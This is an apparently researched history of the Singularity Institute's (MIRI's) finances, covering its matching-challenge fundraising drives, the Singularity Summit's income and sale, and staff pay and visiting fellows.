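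MIRI also counted its new and returning donors for each March-to-March year from 2010 to 2013, but it published the results as charts, with no numbers in the text. Another chart covered "new large donors", people who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and then gave $5,000 in a single year. Without the counts, it is unclear how much of the growth in giving came from new donors and how much from existing donors who gave more.

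In MIRI's *Donor Story #1*, an anonymous donor described how they came to give. Discussions on LessWrong had persuaded the donor, who then checked MIRI's papers and blog mainly as a precaution. Karnofsky's long public critique of the Institute in 2012 increased the donor's trust in it, because the donor thought several of his objections plainly wrong and saw that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rejected them for similar reasons. MIRI chose this story for publication, so it is not evidence of what a typical donor thought. It does suggest that such gifts could come slowly. The donor thought about the decision for four months, then put off acting on it until a "summer matching challenge" provided a reason to give at once.

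## How the matching challenges worked and what they raised

The Institute raised much of its money in short drives, nearly all of them matching challenges, and by 2013 it usually held one in summer and one in winter. From 2011 on, each matched drive brought in between $230,000 and $400,000, counting the match. It is much less clear how much of this money donors would have given without a matching challenge.

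### How a drive worked

The winter 2010 drive was typical. According to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans pledged to match every gift dollar for dollar until 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. Donors reached the target, and in MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* the staff thanked them and offered each a place on a public donor page, with a name, location and reason for giving.

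The Institute announced a total of $250,000, which included the backers' matching money. It also included this money in the totals for most later drives, so its published totals are usually twice what ordinary donors gave.

Some supporters disliked the fundraising methods. In summer 2011 the donation form started at $1,000, and one LessWrong reader wrote that this made them uncomfortable about giving at all. Another donated despite objecting to the artificial urgency of phrases like "Donate now".

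| Drive | Dates | Backers | Limit on the match | Result, including any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 fellowship grant | July–October 2004 | Jason Joachim; others unknown | $10,000 planned | $35,000 |
| Singularity Challenge | 20 December 2005–19 February 2006 | Thiel | $100,000 | filled: $200,000 |
| 2007 challenge | from 10 May 2007 | Thiel | $200,000, plus a possible $50,000 | probably not filled |
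| 2010 Research Challenge | to 28 February 2010 | unknown | $100,000 | donors had given $88,160 shortly before the end |
| Thiel's philanthropy event | December 2010 | Thiel's foundation | $1,000 per guest | unknown |
| Tallinn-Evans challenge | 21 December 2010–20 January 2011 | Tallinn, Evans | $125,000 | filled: $250,000 |
| Summer 2011 | to 31 August 2011 | nineteen backers | $125,000 | filled on 29 August: $250,000 |
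| Winter 2011 | 27 December 2011–20 February 2012 | apparently none | no match; goal of $100,000 | $143,049 |
| Summer 2012 | to 31 July 2012 | Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev, Brandon Reinhart | $150,000 | filled: $300,000 |
| Winter 2012 | 6 December 2012–20 January 2013 | unknown | $115,000 | filled: $230,000 |
| Summer 2013 | to 15 August 2013 | Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall, Andreev | $200,000 | filled: $400,000 |
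| Winter 2013 | to 15 January 2014 | Thiel | $250,000 | filled by 26 December: about $333,000–400,000 |

The table lists no drive for 2008 or 2009, although the Institute may have held one. The last result is an estimate because Thiel matched some gifts at a higher rate than others.

### From a subsistence salary to $400,000

The 2004 drive was meant to give Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI (Emerson 2004). Writing in *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's bulletin, Emerson asked for backers who would match $10,000 of gifts over 90 days. The drive would start only once the Institute had pledges for the whole match. Jason Joachim, who already gave $150 a month, had pledged the first $2,000.

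A 2011 version of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* article puts the result at $35,000, well above the planned $20,000, but cites no source. Yudkowsky's earlier fellowship had paid $24,000 a year, and the Atkinses had also given him free housing. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, an appeal to supporters, he estimated that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year, so $35,000 would have paid him for about a year.

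Thiel's first known match, in the winter of 2005, was ten times as large as the one planned for 2004. According to Wikipedia, the money was meant to pay for more full-time staff, another research fellow and the first Summit, at Stanford.

In May 2007 the Institute doubled its target. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel. According to Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, the pledge was $200,000, with another $50,000 available if donors matched half of the challenge in the first 45 days. The bonus gave supporters a reason to donate early.

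The 2007 drive probably fell short of a full match. Thiel gave $125,000 that year, well under his pledge. MIRI also called its $400,000 drive in summer 2013 the largest in its history, but a full match in 2007 would have equalled that total, and the bonus would have pushed it higher.

Thiel tried a different kind of match in December 2010, at an event for wealthy people in Silicon Valley. His foundation would match each guest's gifts to eight organisations, including the Institute, up to $1,000 per organisation, according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*. The reporter estimated that 200 people attended. On that estimate, the Institute could have received at most $400,000, half of it from Thiel, but the actual sum is unknown.

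### The project list of 2010

In the 2010 Research Challenge, donors could give to the general fund or choose from a list of proposals, many of them for academic papers. The general fund paid for staff, the Summit and the visiting fellows. In *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, Khan (2010) shared the Institute's last appeal with readers of a science blog, when donations were $11,840 short of the $100,000 goal.

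Few donors chose a particular project to fund. Most gifts went to the general fund, and only two papers received earmarked money. The list therefore mainly showed supporters what the Institute hoped to do, and the Institute took on little obligation to carry out any particular project.

| Project | State by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | A paper accepted for a conference that was later cancelled, and a book chapter by Daniel Dewey |
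| Brain emulation and AI | Late, but with several talks and a paper submitted to a journal |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | A chapter submitted to the same book |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | Unfinished; the first author never delivered, and a second had taken over |
| The coherence of human goals | A paper at a 2010 conference on general AI |
| Software minds and economic growth | A 2010 conference paper, still in development for a journal |
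| Answers to common questions about the Singularity | A version existed |
| Introductory web pages | One for academics in place, others pending |
| Grants for visitors | Spent |

Most of the proposals led to something, but often late and in a less finished form than a journal article. The Institute had underestimated how hard it would be to find skilled people to write the papers, through its visiting fellows program or elsewhere. Staff also had to divide their time between the web pages and the Institute's rationality camps. Two other papers, which had funding before the drive began, stalled when the journal *Minds and Machines* cancelled the special issue they were written for.

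The Institute had also planned a system for reporting progress to donors but largely failed to deliver it. Supporters learned what had happened to the papers when someone asked on LessWrong. More than two papers went ahead, so at least some went ahead without earmarked money, and donors' choices of project seem to have had little effect on which papers were written.

### Broader backing and missed deadlines

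Nineteen backers jointly funded the $125,000 match in summer 2011, an average of less than $6,600 each. They included the established donors Zahra, Cartmell and Evans; Luke Nosek, another founder of PayPal; and Louie Helm, the future director of development. The Institute reached its goal near midnight on 29 August, two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011).

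That winter's drive apparently offered no match. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 by 20 January for a new website, research papers and a larger Summit. In early February the Institute was still about $30,000 short, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). It kept the drive open until 20 February and raised $143,048.84 from 101 donors, an average of about $1,400 each, according to MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012).

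Reinhart, who had examined the tax returns a year earlier, was one of the backers of the summer 2012 drive. Donors could earmark gifts for CFAR, and MIRI promised to spend those gifts only on CFAR. Part of the $300,000 may therefore have paid for rationality training.

When donors had given $70,000 of the $150,000, Muehlhauser described the drive's difficulties in *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). One donor had not paid a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser knew one or two people who could write up Yudkowsky's technical ideas, but the Institute lacked the cash to hire them. Much of his work went into reforming the organisation, which he called "generally unexciting to donors". A donor later commented that the match had been filled.

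The next drive had a smaller target, and the Institute extended that deadline too. The drive ran for 45 days and raised $230,000 for the following year's work, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013).

By the summer of 2013 the Summit had been sold, so MIRI could ask for money for research alone in its *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013). Its plans included more workshops and early steps towards a team of mathematicians. The drive reached its goal only hours before the deadline. According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), the staff announced at 8:45 on the last evening that they needed another $555, and Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later.

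### Three dollars for one

Thiel backed the winter 2013 drive on more generous terms, matching ordinary gifts dollar for dollar and giving three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor". MIRI used this term for someone who had given it less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000.

| Gift | Employer adds | Thiel adds | MIRI receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 from any donor | – | $1,000 | $2,000 |
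| $4,999 from a new donor | – | $4,999 | $9,998 |
| $5,000 from a new donor | – | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $2,500 from a new donor whose employer matches gifts | $2,500 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

The last dollar needed to reach the threshold was worth more than $10,000 to MIRI. Donors could reach it more easily by pledging $834 a month for six months, and Thiel would match the whole pledge immediately. MIRI also accepted bitcoin and XRP at that day's market value.

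Donors used up the match three weeks early. In *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013), MIRI credited the 3-to-1 offer with attracting ten new large donors, "an uncommonly high number". The offer probably helped, but MIRI had pointed out in its appeal that both cryptocurrencies had recently jumped in price, so some supporters may simply have had more to give.

The published terms allow an estimate of what the donors themselves gave. Ten new large donors gave at least $50,000 between them. If they gave exactly that, Thiel owed $150,000 for their gifts, and the remaining $100,000 of his match required $100,000 in ordinary gifts. Donors would then have given $150,000 in all, and the drive would have raised $400,000. If the ten gave more, a smaller total from donors would have used up the match. About $83,000 from new large donors alone would have used up all $250,000, for a total of about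 $333,000.

With a dollar-for-dollar match, other donors would have had to give $250,000 for MIRI to receive Thiel's full $250,000. The higher rate let MIRI receive it with at least $100,000 less from them. This was a good deal for MIRI if Thiel would otherwise have kept the money, or if the ten new donors kept giving. If he had planned to give $250,000 anyway, MIRI may have lost some donations by ending its appeal early.

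### How much of a year's gifts came from drives

The known totals suggest that one successful drive supplied roughly a third of a year's gifts.

| Period | Drive | Raised, including the match | All gifts in the period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to February 2011 | Tallinn-Evans | $250,000 | $500,000–700,000 | 36–50% |
| 2011 | Summer | $250,000 | $664,211 | 38% |
| 2012 | Summer | $300,000 | $1,006,055 | 30% |
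| March 2013 to February 2014 | Summer and winter | $733,000–800,000 | $1,659,000 | 44–48% |

The total for the year to February 2011 is the staff's rough estimate, published by Open Philanthropy. The 2010 tax return gives a higher figure for gifts, and the Tallinn-Evans drive's total is 33 per cent of that figure.

The two drives of 2013 supplied 65 to 71 per cent of that year's gifts, excluding the $525,000 in XRP. This assumes that donors and backers paid what they had promised by the end of February, although some had pledged monthly gifts that would arrive later.

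The percentages all include the backers' money. Ordinary donors gave $150,000 in the summer 2012 drive, or 15 per cent of the year's contributions. If the backers would have given their half anyway, the drive added at most $150,000, and probably less, because some ordinary donors would have given without it.

### Whether matching brought in new money

During the summer 2011 drive, a LessWrong reader asked what the backers planned to do with their money if nobody matched it. Unless they had agreed to spend it on a giant party, the reader wrote, they would presumably give it to the Institute once the drive ended. GiveWell made the same argument more generally in a December 2011 blog post, *Why You Shouldn't Let "Donation Matching" Affect Your Giving*. Large donors often give the full amount whatever other people do, GiveWell argued, so a promise to double a small gift can be misleading, and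 donors should choose a charity as if there were no match.

One of the backers answered with a plan they called "totally non-binding". They had set aside $1,100 and would give the Institute a share of it equal to the share of the goal that the drive reached. If donors gave only 80 per cent of the goal, the Institute would get 80 per cent of the money and the rest would go on a party. Other people's gifts would therefore have increased this backer's donation, which their employer would also match. But the $1,100 was only about 1 per cent of the match, and the backer put the plan in this form only after reading the objection.

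The evidence is mixed on whether Thiel's giving depended on the matches. In 2007 he gave less than his maximum pledge, as he would have if he only matched what others gave. But Zahra and Cartmell gave $198,000 between them that year. If the drive counted their gifts, Thiel owed more than $125,000 and may have paid the rest in 2008. He then gave $250,000 in the year to February 2011, when other people backed the main winter drive, and another $250,000 as the backer in 2013. Since he gave the same amount both times, he may have had that sum in mind whether or not there was a match.

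A match can also fail to multiply a gift even when the backers' promise is sincere. If donors are going to use up the whole match before the deadline anyway, one more gift only takes matching money that would have gone to another gift. This was probably true of ordinary gifts in winter 2013, when the match ran out three weeks early. Hoffman's $555 is a better case for the Institute, because without it the summer drive might have ended with part of the match unclaimed.

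A match may still persuade ordinary donors to give more. Karlan and List tested this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007) by sending letters, some with a match offer and some without, to about 50,000 past donors to an American political charity. The offer raised the money received per letter by 19 per cent, not counting the match, but matching each dollar with two or three worked no better than matching it with one. If the Institute's donors had responded in the same way in summer 2012, about $24,000 of their $150,000 would have been due to the match, or 8 per cent of the $300,000 the drive raised.

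*Matched Fundraising* (2011), Huck and Rasul's experiment with operagoers in Munich, was less favourable to matching. People gave less themselves when offered a match than when told only that a large donor had already made a gift. The charity would have done better to announce the large gift without offering a match. Neither experiment is a close guide to the Institute, whose supporters were few, unusually committed and often in touch with its staff. The 3-to-1 offer also rewarded first gifts above a threshold rather than giving every donor a higher rate.

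The Institute's own drives don't clearly show whether matching increased donations. Donors gave about $2,550 a day in the winter drive of 2011, which was apparently unmatched, and almost exactly the same in the matched drive a year later. They gave about $4,000 a day in the matched Tallinn-Evans drive. Too much else changed between these winters to isolate the effect of matching, and a matched drive that stops at its limit may understate how much people were willing to give.

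There is better evidence that deadlines prompted gifts. The 2011 winter drive had no match, yet about half of its money came in the last two or three weeks. Some of it would probably have been given later anyway. In a comment on the 3-to-1 offer, one supporter described their $5,000 gift as borrowed from their expected future donations. The Institute's contributions also fell by 12 per cent in 2011, although it filled a $250,000 drive that summer and received part of the money from another in January. Earlier gifts were still useful, because the Institute had too little cash to hire people it had already found.

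Small gifts also helped the Institute with the public support test, whether or not the backers would have given anyway. But the limit on a match could send money elsewhere. When the winter 2013 drive reached its limit, MIRI told supporters who were choosing between MIRI and CFAR to give to CFAR, whose own drive was far behind. At least one person who usually gave only to MIRI gave to CFAR as a result.

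## The Singularity Summit as a source of income

The Institute held the Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. At first the conference lost money. From 2009 it supplied 17 to 31 per cent of the Institute's yearly revenue, but probably very little profit. The Institute probably made far more by selling the Summit in December 2012 than it had by running it.

### From free entry to $635

The first Summit, at Stanford in 2006, was free to attend. It cost $110,000, and the Institute and its sponsors paid all of it, according to a comment under *Singularity Summit 2008*, an announcement now on LessWrong.

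The Institute was already charging for entry in 2007, although Reinhart wrote in *SIAI* that entry stayed free until 2008. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) offered tickets for $50 and explained that events of this kind normally cost hundreds of dollars, but the Institute wanted a large audience. The price included two lunches and a reception, according to Boing Boing (2007). Bailey (2007) put attendance at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The event cost $101,577, or about $169 per visitor, which was more than three times the ticket price.

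According to the LessWrong comment, ticket sales for 2007 were $50,000, which would mean 1,000 tickets at $50 each. At that price, Bailey's 600 visitors would have paid only $30,000. Perhaps many buyers did not attend, some paid more than $50, or one of the figures is wrong. Whether sales were $30,000 or $50,000, they covered no more than half the cost.

In 2008 the Summit moved to San Jose and the Institute raised the price, because the first two Summits had done well in the press but had not brought in much money. The notice *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* limited places to 500. Thiel and Cartmell, two of the Institute's largest donors, promised to give the Institute two dollars for every dollar spent on tickets. That year's fifteen partners included Clarium Capital (Thiel's investment firm) and Cartmell Holdings, so some of the new sponsorship may have come from people who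 were already giving.

A weekend ticket cost $498 by October 2009, when more than 800 people attended the Summit in New York, according to Myers. In early August 2012, a two-day ticket for that October's Summit in San Francisco cost $635, and the price was about to rise again, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

| Year | Ticket | Attendance | Conference income | Known cost | Share of the year's revenue |
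|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | free | | none from tickets | $110,000 | |
| 2007 | $50 | about 600 | about $50,000 from tickets | $101,577 | |
| 2008 | | 500 at most | | | |
| 2009 | $498 | more than 800 | $194,686 | | 31% |
| 2010 | | about 1,000 | $158,891 | | 17% |
| 2011 | $485 | | $282,134 | | 30% |
| 2012 | $635 in early August | | $295,086 | | 18% |

The income figures from 2010 on are the program service revenue in ProPublica's tables. The 2010 attendance figure comes from the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011, which puts attendance at the Summit at about 1,000 people. That is a round number for a typical year, but it fits 2010 best, because Reinhart had heard that the 2010 Summit was the largest so far.

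Most visitors in 2009 cannot have paid the full price of $498. That year's income equals 391 tickets at that price, but the audience was more than twice that number, and some of the money came from sponsors. Speakers and journalists presumably got in free, and people who booked early probably paid less, as they did in 2012.

The price still put some supporters off. Before the 2011 Summit, one complained that even $485 was too much to persuade their family to come. Another pointed out that fan conventions usually charged under $100 and a similar-looking conference charged $65. They were told that the Summit did not yet have much corporate sponsorship or many paid booths, so visitors had to cover more of the cost.

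### Whether it made a profit

According to the record on Open Philanthropy's website, the Institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", presumably meaning that it brought in a little more than it cost. The record describes its financial figures as rough estimates, and the tax returns are not much help in checking this claim.

The returns spread the conference's costs over several lines, and their figures for program service revenue may understate what the Summit brought in. The money that Thiel and Cartmell added to ticket sales in 2008 was a gift, and charities can often report sponsors' payments as contributions.

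The 2010 figures allow a rough estimate of the Summit's profit. The staff put the Institute's expenses at $500,000 a year. If that excluded the Summit, the Summit would have cost about $145,000, the rest of the spending on the return. With income of $158,891, it would have made a profit of about $14,000, or 9 per cent of income, which fits "slightly". But the $500,000 is a round number, and if the Institute's other expenses were really $485,000, the Summit made no profit.

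The estimate also leaves out staff time, which matters even more. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, organised the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012 and earned about $50,000 a year. If she spent half her time on the 2010 Summit, her work on it cost $25,000, which would turn the estimated profit into a loss of about $11,000. Michael Vassar, the president, also put a lot of work into the conference. Leaving out salaries is reasonable when calculating whether the Summit added cash, since the Institute would have paid its staff anyway. But a donor deciding whether the Summit was a good use of the Institute's resources should count them.

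Reinhart was more optimistic and thought the Summit could grow into a reliable source of yearly revenue. He wrote that its results on his revenue chart improved each year, but the 2010 return, which he had not yet seen, shows conference income 18 per cent lower than in 2009. If the 2010 Summit was the first to make a profit, the Institute must have cut its costs or received sponsorship that it reported elsewhere. Conference income rose by 78 per cent in 2011, but the Institute's total spending also rose, and there is no separate figure for how much of it went to the conference.

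### Press, contacts and new donors

The Institute had reasons besides ticket income to run the Summit. Reinhart argued that because the conference paid for itself, anything else it achieved was "effectively free". He mentioned the contacts people made there, coverage in *Popular Science*, the *Guardian* and *TIME*, and hundreds of thousands of online viewers for the recordings. He also expected the publicity to bring in donations later and make the Institute's ideas seem less strange, so that experts could work on them without embarrassment.

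The Summit brought publicity, but it is hard to say how much this helped with experts. Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London for the 2009 Summit because they thought the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. She also quoted a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had not attended and who said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. This is only one student's impression, though his department was a leading one and near the Institute.

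There is better evidence for the value of the contacts. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit and later wrote two papers that introduced the Singularity to mainstream philosophers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The newsletter credits Vassar with building the relationships with Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. Vassar might have met them without a conference, but an invitation to speak to several hundred people is a good way to start a relationship. Karnofsky, however, told the staff in 2011 that speaking at the Summit was only a loose connection with the Institute, not an endorsement.

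The Summit does not seem to have been the main source of large donors. In MIRI's survey of its larger donors, all but about ten of the replies cited Yudkowsky's writing. The survey may understate the Summit's influence, because it was about first contact, and attending a conference can lead someone who already reads the blog to start giving.

The Summit may also have reduced donations to the Institute. MIRI later noted that some supporters had bought tickets instead of donating, but did not say how many. Suppose the 2012 Summit kept 5 per cent of its income, or about $14,750. If 24 people who paid $635 for a ticket would otherwise have donated that money, the Institute would have been better off that year without the conference, not counting any new donors it attracted.

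### The sale to Singularity University

In late 2011, Singularity University approached the Institute about buying the Summit, and they closed the deal a year later. Singularity University (2012) announced in a press release on 6 December that it had also acquired the Institute's brand and the singularity.org domain. It planned to expand the conference to cover the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine and design. The Institute would help produce the Summit "in some succeeding years". Muehlhauser compared the sale to a startup founder's "successful exit" and credited Vassar with building something worth buying.

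In MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal published on the same day as the press release, the Institute told donors that most of the proceeds of the sale would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers rather than pay for daily operations. Without this explanation, donors might have assumed that an organisation that had just sold its conference no longer needed their gifts.

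Neither side announced a price. The best evidence is the $332,324 gain that the Institute reported from sales of assets in 2012, which very probably came from the deal. The Institute owned little else that could have produced such a gain. Its total assets had a recorded value of $439,304 at the end of 2011, and it would have had to sell all of them for about 1.76 times that value to gain as much. The Summit and the brand had almost no recorded value, so the gain should be close to the price.

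The timing also fits, because the Institute used cash accounting and would have reported a payment at the December closing in its 2012 return. Its net assets rose by $321,847 that year, as one would expect if it had saved most of the proceeds.

The $332,324 may not be the full price. The $365,806 gain in 2013 seems likely to have been a second payment, which would bring the total to $698,130. The price was therefore probably between $330,000 and $700,000. The accountant's review for 2012, on MIRI's website, may give the exact terms.

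Even the lower figure, $332,324, is large compared with what the Summit earned. To match it, the Institute would have had to keep 36 per cent of its $930,797 conference income from 2009 to 2012 as profit. Nobody at the Institute claimed a margin anywhere near that. At the 9 per cent estimated for 2010, a conference the size of the 2012 Summit would have made about $26,000 a year and taken more than twelve years to earn the same amount. In return, the Institute gave up a name it had used for twelve years and its best-known way of reaching the public.

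If "most" of the proceeds means more than half, the fund for Friendly AI researchers received at least $166,000 from the 2012 payment. Muehlhauser said in the press release that the Institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. He and Vassar had reason to be pleased with the deal, but its value depended on whether the Institute could find such people.

### How much of the 2013 fall in spending came from the Summit

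The Institute's spending fell by $612,006 in 2013, and the end of the Summit probably explains about half of that. The 2012 conference cost about $295,000 (48 per cent of the fall) if it broke even, or about $269,000 (44 per cent) if it made a 9 per cent profit.

Willey left at the end of 2012, partly because the Summit had been her job and partly because she had moved to Michigan. If she still earned about $50,000, adding her salary to the break-even estimate raises the Summit's share to 56 per cent. The separation of CFAR probably explains much of the rest.

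Program service revenue fell from $295,086 to $1,203 in the same year. The Institute lost about as much income as it saved in conference costs, and MIRI had no plans to sell tickets to a new conference. Giving up the Summit freed staff time for research but, apart from the proceeds of the sale, very little money.

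## Staff, pay and visiting fellows

The Institute never had a large staff. It supported one researcher in its first years, and had four full-time employees in early 2011 and about seven core staff in early 2012. It also relied on visitors, contractors and volunteers, some of whom received a room or an hourly fee while others received nothing. Yudkowsky had the highest known pay, and until 2014 most wage spending went to him and the few other officers.

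### From a research grant to a salary

Yudkowsky is the only person known to have lived on the Institute's money before 2004, when he was still paid through research grants. Reinhart's examination, *SIAI*, dates these grants to 2002–2004 in one passage and 2002–2005 in another, so how he was paid in 2005 is slightly uncertain.

The Institute stated in its returns that no public funds went into the grants, presumably to reassure readers that an officer was not living on money the public had given for research. This would not have settled whether the pay was reasonable, since a gift belongs to the charity no matter who made it. But few donors would have called $24,000 a year and free housing excessive.

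In March 2004 the Institute hired its second full-time employee, Tyler Emerson. By May, Emerson had used his bulletin to introduce Michael Anissimov as advocacy director. According to Wikipedia, Anissimov had spoken for the Institute as a volunteer at a Yale conference in 2003. He may still have been unpaid in 2004.

Yudkowsky moved to a salary in 2006, and officers' pay jumped on Reinhart's chart, partly because the chart had counted his earlier pay as grants. Officers' pay then fell each year to 2009, even though Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20 per cent in 2008, so the Institute must have been spending less on its other officers. Reinhart praised the Institute for cutting officers' pay while expanding its programs, but the trend had reversed by the time he wrote. The two salaries known from the 2009 return total $147,633, while officers' pay on the 2010 return was $201,200. Most of the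 difference was probably the salary of Amy Willey, who joined in December 2009.

### Thirteen months' pay in one year

The 2009 return shows $95,550 for Yudkowsky and $52,083 for Vassar. Yudkowsky told Reinhart that his figure includes his January 2010 salary, which the payroll company paid early. The amount supports his explanation, since it equals exactly thirteen monthly payments of $7,350, or $88,200 a year.

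Yudkowsky's 2010 pay should then have covered only eleven months, or $80,850. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. They may have taken this figure from the eleven-month total, in which case it understates his normal annual salary by about $8,000.

Vassar's figure may also cover a period other than twelve months. It equals ten months' pay at $62,500 a year, which would fit his becoming president in early 2009 and the $60,000 salary that staff later reported for him. It also equals twelve and a half months' pay at $50,000 a year, so the payroll error may have affected him too.

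| Person | Role | 2009 return | Staff's rough yearly figure, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | research fellow | $95,550 (thirteen months) | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar | president | $52,083 | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey | chief operating officer | | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | research fellow | | $36,000 |

In 2011 the staff listed only these four as full-time employees, and their salaries came to $226,000. Few of them were working directly on how to build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality, Salamon was trying to get the Institute's ideas into academic journals, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet.

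### Whether this was much for the Bay Area

Reinhart had guessed $70,000 for Yudkowsky by taking a programmer's pay and subtracting something because the employer was a charity. He still thought software developers were the right comparison, and that Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more in industry. One reader had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially good programmer. Another replied that the fair comparison was with the programmer he would have become if he had spent those years in industry. Someone speaking from experience wrote that a hedge fund or a bank would easily pay as much to a person who knew some mathematics.

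Several readers thought Vassar's pay was low. One wrote that $52,000 was not much in New York, San Francisco or even North Dakota. Another passed on advice from programmer friends who had moved to San Francisco that anything under $90,000 there would feel like subsistence. Yudkowsky's $88,200 was just below that figure, and Salamon's $36,000 was far below it. The return listed Vassar and Yudkowsky as working 40 hours a week, but one reader recalled hearing that they worked about 60, which would put Yudkowsky's pay at about $28 an hour.

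Yudkowsky defended his pay by the needs of his work rather than by market rates. He wrote that the Institute's mission depended on his work, and that on a smaller income he would have to spend time and energy on getting by. Another commenter concluded that Yudkowsky should do his charitable giving by accepting a lower salary, up to the point where a further cut would make him less effective. Only Yudkowsky could say where that point lay, but donors had some check on his answer, because three recent major donors sat on the board and outnumbered its other two members, Vassar and Yudkowsky.

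Reinhart suggested moving the Institute somewhere cheaper, so low salaries would go further. One reader wondered whether the Institute could leave one person in the Bay Area to keep up its contacts and send the researchers elsewhere. Others thought the group would lose too much conversation if it were split up. The Institute stayed in the Bay Area and moved to a larger office in the centre of Berkeley in 2013.

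Yudkowsky's salary seems moderate for the region but high for the Institute. It was nearly two and a half times Salamon's, though both were research fellows. In 2014, after the management had changed, he was still paid more than the executive director. He received $103,120 and Luke Muehlhauser, who held that post, received $67,000, according to ProPublica.

### The Visiting Fellows Program

Housing a visitor cost the Institute far less than employing a researcher. In summer 2009 it gathered fifteen LessWrong readers in a big house in Santa Clara. Salamon then opened the program to applicants all year round in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). The Institute would pay for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, "but no other stipend". Her next notice, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), described the fellows as volunteers and offered stays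 of between a week and three months.

At that stage the Institute estimated the cost at about $1,000 per person a month, including international flights. Fifteen people staying for three months would have cost about $45,000, roughly half of Yudkowsky's annual pay.

Selection was informal, with applicants emailing a few lines about themselves. Salamon urged people not to rule themselves out. Nineteen people had written by the time she found one of their messages in her spam filter. She wanted people skilled in mathematics or philosophy, but also managers, web designers and anyone unusually competent at something the Institute had not realised it needed.

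Fellows wrote conference papers, improved the LessWrong wiki and built a website that let people combine their own forecasts about AI. In 2009 a software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of holiday at the institute, working on the Summit's website and on papers with the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. In 2010 Kaj Sotala helped Yudkowsky with his book by sitting beside him as he wrote. Yudkowsky had found the writing slow without the constant feedback he used to get on his blog, and with Sotala there he beat his previous record for words written in a day.

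By February 2011 the Institute was also paying some of the participants. Karnofsky's notes put the program's cost at about $15,000 a month but are inconsistent about who was paid. According to one sentence, every fellow received room, board and $1,500 a month. According to the next, only Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk and Jasen Murray, who ran the program, received the $1,500, and the others received just room and board. If the earlier estimate of $1,000 for living costs and travel still held, $15,000 would have supported six people under the first version and about ten under the second. The second version is more likely to be right because it names the people who were paid.

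The staff told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. It cost $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, equal to 24 per cent of all the gifts on the 2010 return. The program had cost less before it paid stipends, so covering its costs up to the interview probably took less in donations than that rate suggests. However, the staff did not list the gifts they meant, and Murray was the main person Karnofsky interviewed.

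The Swedish developer's case shows how the claim could be true. The developer returned to the Institute's house that autumn and found a job in the Bay Area, partly to earn money to donate. But someone willing to spend a holiday working for the Institute might well have become a donor anyway. The program may have been more valuable for finding workers. De Blanc was a visiting fellow in 2009 and a research fellow by 2011, and Sotala was writing papers for the Institute full-time by 2012.

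The program ended in that form in March 2011. Murray's next project was a "Rationality Bootcamp" from June to mid-August, so the Institute was already moving from hosting researchers to teaching rationality.

### Contractors and volunteers under Muehlhauser

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled assuming that he was not special enough to be even an unpaid visiting fellow, until Louie Helm persuaded him over Skype to apply. He was running the Institute within nine months of that first contact. He also admitted that his promotion had hurt the research team, which lost him as a researcher.

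He began publishing monthly reports on what each person was doing, starting with MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). Willey spent that whole month preparing the next Summit, which was ten months away.

On Helm's advice, the Institute also changed how it staffed its work. According to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), it planned to have hourly contractors and volunteers, most of them working remotely, do most of the work. They would edit, typeset and do research, while the core staff kept the tasks that needed their rarer knowledge. The charity sometimes had trouble meeting its payroll, and hourly contractors were a smaller commitment than employees. For one specialised job, the Institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs a grant of $20,000, more than half of what Salamon had earned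 in a year, to write a paper on Yudkowsky's theory of decision-making.

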